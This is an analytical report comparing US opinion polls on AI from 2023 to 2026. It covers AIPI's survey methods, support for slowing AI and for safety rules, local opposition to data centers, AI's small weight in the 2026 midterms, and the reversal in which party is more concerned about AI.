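After criticism of its earlier polls, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wrote another with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of AI regulation. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely California voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. This is the best evidence that AIPI's wording hadn't created the majority. But some of this support was soft, since the lead fell from 37 points on the first question to 26 when people had to say which side's arguments they agreed with, and to 15 when the poll named prominent people and groups on each side.

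### AIPI's figures by year and by age

AIPI found 62% of voters more concerned than excited about AI in July 2023 and 56% in June 2026. This difference may not reflect a real fall in concern, because it is only just outside the combined margin of error of about 5.3 points and the surveys used different methods. The first surveyed voters from YouGov's panel, while the second surveyed likely voters from panels supplied by Cint. The 2026 survey also added a "not sure" option, which 6% chose. Excluding them raises the concerned share to about 60%.

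The order of the questions also matters. In January 2025, AIPI began by asking people how they felt about AI, and 50% were concerned. In June 2026, it asked how they felt only after 13 questions about AI policy, several of which mentioned bioweapons or loss of control. The new order could have raised reported concern by several points even if nobody's opinion had changed.

AIPI's 2026 survey found the opposite age pattern to Pew's. Concern was lowest among voters aged 18 to 34, at 41%, and highest among those 65 and over, at 73%. Pew's figure for adults under 30 that month was 55%.

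The different answer options can't easily explain why Pew and AIPI disagree about young adults. More people choose Pew's middle option than AIPI's neutral and "not sure" answers combined, which should make Pew's concerned share lower than AIPI's. It is slightly lower nationally but 14 points higher among the young. AIPI also uses different age bands and excludes unlikely voters, but sampling is a more probable cause. Opt-in samples are least accurate for young adults, and an age group of 200 people has a margin of error of at least 7 points. Careless answers would also shrink large majorities, which fits the lower support for the off switch among AIPI's youngest voters (74%). Gallup, using a probability sample, also found that the young are now more negative than average, as Pew did, so AIPI's age pattern is probably wrong.

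### How AIPI's findings compare with other polls

AIPI's finding that more people want AI to slow down than speed up holds in every comparable poll. The size of the majority depends partly on whether the poll lets people say that the current pace is fine. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the AIMS survey asked about the pace of AI in 2023. The polling firm Public First also asked 2,052 people about it in March that year. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is the strongest test because it surveyed a probability sample of 2,140 adults, on 24–28 September.

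| Poll | Slow down, or too fast | Same pace, or about right | Speed up, or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | 33% | 39% | 11% |
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% |
| AIPI, July 2023 | 72% | not offered | 12% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

AIPI's 72% was therefore probably too high as an estimate of how many people in 2023 actively wanted a slowdown. Its figure for a pause was lower, with 49% in favor and 25% opposed. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that AI Impacts warns may have its own agenda, got almost the same result when it surveyed 2,444 people in April 2023. After reading messages for and against a pause on AI research, 51% supported it and 25% opposed it. YouGov's polls that spring found between 56% and 69% in favor of a six-month pause. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 49% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected the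 reverse, so some people who supported a pause did not expect AI to do more harm than good.

Support for safety rules is just as strong in polls that AIPI had no part in. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that in a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found 86% in favor of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% against. Both questions mention slower development as a drawback, but it isn't much of one to the many people who already think AI is moving too fast.

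AIPI's results also suggest that most people don't favor a ban, and two other polls had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in September, concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options that month, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. That 30% is larger than the 21% who chose a ban over standards in AIPI's results.

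Other polls only partly support AIPI on China. Americans may rank safety above winning the AI race, but most still want the U.S. to win it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. But in Gallup's survey, 79% called it important for the U.S. to have more advanced AI than other countries.

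AIPI's evidence is weaker on who should oversee AI. In June 2026, 62% of the voters it polled preferred government-led standards, while 24% preferred company-led ones. Gallup let people choose more than one answer and found nearly equal support for the government making the rules (54%) and companies writing a shared set together (53%). Gallup also found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI for safety, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies themselves. AIPI's question about standards didn't offer independent experts as a choice.

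## How much AI matters to voters, and how far it divides the parties

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but only 1% or 2% name it when pollsters ask an open-ended question about the most important problem or issue. Data centers became a campaign issue in 2026, though they don't seem to have decided many races in the November midterms. Republicans and Democrats are both more worried than enthusiastic about AI. Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats, but now Democrats are more worried.

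### Issues that people name themselves

Gallup's telephone interviewers regularly ask adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" They offer no list, and Gallup sorts the replies into categories afterwards. People can name several problems, so the July 2026 percentages added up to 133%. AI has no category of its own, so answers about it probably go under "Advancement of computers/technology", along with any other worries about technology.

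In Gallup's monthly tables, that category was at 1% in April, August and September 2026 and rounded to zero in the other six months since January. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), which breaks down the July results, puts about 3 of 1,200 respondents in it. Since 1% is only a dozen people, the August and September readings aren't enough to show that mentions of AI are rising. In September, 31% named an economic problem, 30% the government or poor leadership, and 10% immigration.

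Offering respondents a list of issues changes the results a lot, as Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) shows. When Pew asked 1,793 adults to say in their own words which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about, 2% named technology or AI, 27% named the economy, and 27% gave no answer. Another 1,761 adults got the same question with five issues to choose from and a space for others. In this group, 47% chose the economy and 19% chose health care, compared with 4% who named health care without a list. AI wasn't on the list and at most 3% wrote it in, though it would probably have done better as a listed option.

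People also name AI more often when they can choose several issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from 8–12 October, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. But 85% counted the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. Respondents chose more than three of these five issues on average, so 35% is low.

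Some evidence suggests that AI is becoming more important to voters. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in September 2026 that 16% of respondents named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December (Boudreau 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*). AI was still far behind jobs and the cost of living.

### Fear of extinction as a voting issue

Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the online magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters about AI's dangers and their own priorities. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

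Only about 2% of voters both thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and ranked it among their top two issues. Roughly 7% of voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high, compared with about 5% of all other voters. Rounding makes both percentages approximate, but voters who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a top issue.

"Don't care" overstates the data, because voters had only two choices and may have had more immediate worries. Some who called extinction likely may think it is decades away, or may have answered without much conviction. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares it to abortion, which hurt Republicans more than polls had suggested once the Supreme Court overturned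 *Roe v. Wade*.

In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 74% of likely voters thought AI would become more important, though people can expect this without changing which issues they vote on today.

### Data centers close to home

Far more people object to a data center near their home than rank AI as a top issue. The spring figures below come from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) and a March poll by Quinnipiac University. The later figures come from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) and EconoTimes' report of Quinnipiac's September poll.

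| Poll (2026) | Oppose | Support | Neutral or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 72% | 21% | 7% |

Quinnipiac's poll, unlike Annenberg's, had no middle option. In the spring, opposition to data centers was 16 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll than in Annenberg's, while support was only 3 points higher, which suggests that people without a firm view lean heavily against them.

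Other pollsters got similar results. In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Opposition was 69% in a SurveyMonkey poll and 75% in an August poll of 2,045 registered voters (TechRadar, 2026).

Opposition to local data centers is a poor guide to opinion of AI itself. Between Annenberg's two surveys, that opposition rose 12 points, while the share expecting AI to have a bad effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. Heavy AI users were much less likely than non-users to expect a bad effect (29% against 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% against 64%).

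Quinnipiac asked the opponents in its March poll about three possible reasons. Electricity costs were a reason for 72%, water use for 64% and noise for 41%. Fear of AI wasn't one of the three, so the poll can't show how many opponents had that reason.

*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide bans on data centers weakens if companies promise to pay the electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. AIPI's AI safety guardrails, which do neither, also reduced opposition. Because different concessions had similar effects, neither result identifies the main objection.

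### Jobs and electricity bills

Issue rankings could understate AI's influence if voters name other issues when their worry is about AI. A voter who expects to lose work to AI may say "jobs", and one who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill may say "the cost of living".

Answers about jobs can't include much concern about AI, because few people gave them. Gallup's category for unemployment and jobs stayed between 1% and 3% from January to September 2026, and only 1% named jobs in Pew's open-ended question. Even if everyone in Gallup's jobs category was thinking of AI, jobs and technology together would come to less than 4% in any month.

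AI could matter more to voters through its effect on electricity bills. In September, 13% of Gallup's respondents named inflation or the cost of living as the country's most important problem. Quinnipiac's March figures imply that 47% of all adults opposed a local data center at least partly because of electricity costs. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that a majority of the 3,424 adults AP-NORC and the University of Chicago polled in July were extremely or very concerned about data centers' effect on electricity prices or the water supply.

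But Gallup doesn't separate electricity from rent or groceries, so nobody can tell how much of that 13% comes from data centers. A voter who wants a lower electricity bill also isn't necessarily asking for safer AI, since a policy that made companies pay for their own power could satisfy that voter without addressing extinction or loss of control.

### The November 2026 midterms

In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). By late August, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, and his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, had each run advertisements attacking the other's past support for data centers, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

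The newspaper also cites a July Quinnipiac poll in which 24% of the state's voters approved of how Shapiro was handling data centers and 56% approved of him overall. At least 32% of voters therefore approved of him overall without approving of his handling of data centers, which they may have disliked or had no opinion about.

In national surveys, voters put issues other than AI first. The AP Voter Poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

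CBS News exit polling (2026) found that Ohio voters who opposed data centers in their community voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race. This doesn't show that data centers won him votes, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose them. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed them. If voters were evenly divided between the parties, held those views and all voted for their own party, opponents of data centers would still favor the Democrat by 56% to 44%.

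"What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026), published in Transformer, which covers AI policy, similarly concluded that nationally, AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well.

### How the parties changed places

Pew's question about concern and excitement has the longest record of results by party. The 2023 and 2025 figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), which counts independents with the party they lean toward. For 2021, that report gives only the Democrats' figure, but Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts Republicans about 15 points above Democrats that year. The 2026 figures come from Pew's *Democrats are now more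 worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs* (September 2026).

| "More concerned than excited" | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | about 46% | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Concern about AI was 13 points higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2023, but 7 points higher among Democrats in 2026. Republican concern fell between 2023 and 2025 and then stayed about level, while Democratic concern rose throughout. These shifts offset each other, so the national figure hardly changed.

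YouGov found a similar reversal by ideology in concern about AI ending the human race. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. These are small groups from an opt-in panel, but the 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be due to chance.

### Which questions divide the parties

The partisan gap varies greatly from question to question. In this table, the Gallup figures are from 2025 and the rest are from 2026.

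| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 59% | 52% | 7 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Oppose local data centers (Annenberg, summer) | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac) | 49% | 28% | 21 |
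| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, summer) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 88% | 59% | 29 |
| Oppose the military using AI to select targets (Quinnipiac) | 72% | 27% | 45 |

On most of these questions, majorities of both parties gave the same answer. The parties differ more in how strongly they feel. In Quinnipiac's poll, the gap between them was 21 points for "very concerned" but 11 points when "somewhat concerned" is included (89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans). The 7-point gap on daily life could be due to chance, since each party made up only part of a sample of 1,397.

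Republicans and Democrats are closest on whether safety rules should exist. Gallup found a 9-point gap on that, and AIPI found none when it asked about racing China in 2024. The gap is wider on whether the government is doing enough. In 2026 that question also involves judging the Trump administration, and a Republican who wants safety rules may well think the administration is already doing enough. The gap on safety rules is smaller partly because support is near 80% or 90% in both parties, which leaves little room for a difference.

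The partisan gap is much larger when a question names politicians. In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. Among Democrats, 73% said she would have, compared with 8% of Republicans, a gap of 65 points. This was still the smallest gap among the survey's eight policy areas. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

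Neither party has yet won the public's confidence on AI. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026) asked 3,554 adults in July which party they agreed with on 12 policy areas. On AI, 22% chose the Democrats, 23% the Republicans and 51% neither. The next highest share for "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit.

### Does opinion follow the party in the White House?

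Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did under President Biden, but Democrats worry more under President Trump. People may worry more about AI when the other party is in power. The Washington Times (2026) connects the change to a new administration that promotes AI and favors deregulation.

Trust in regulators fits this explanation well. In March 2025, soon after Trump took office, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found the same division over the U.S. government in February 2026, and its title describes this as a change from earlier results.

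A change of president explains concern about AI itself less well. Democratic concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023 under a Democratic president, about as much as Republican concern did. The Washington Times reports that the parties rated AI companies about equally in 2024, when Biden was president. After Trump took office, the parties were equally concerned in June 2025, and Democrats became more concerned than Republicans only in 2026, so the change of president can't be the whole explanation unless its effect was slow. On YouGov's extinction question, conservatives were no less worried under Trump than under Biden.

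Concern about the environment may have contributed. Ramakrishnan and Sanders report that the share of Democrats who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in July 2026. Among Republicans it was about 4 in 10. But the rise among Democrats could itself be a result of partisanship, if they came to dislike an industry they associate with Trump.

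The polls can't separate these causes, because the presidency has changed hands only once since Pew first asked its question, and data centers spread and AI became more capable over the same period. Some people may also have changed parties without changing their minds about AI. PBS News reports that young voters were less likely to back House Republicans in 2026 than they had been to support Trump in 2024, and concern has risen most among young people. If worried young people left the Republican Party, its average concern would fall even if nobody became less worried.

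Interviewing the same people before and after January 2025 would show how many changed their minds and how many changed parties. To measure the president's influence, a pollster could describe one AI policy to all respondents but tell only a random half that Trump supports it.
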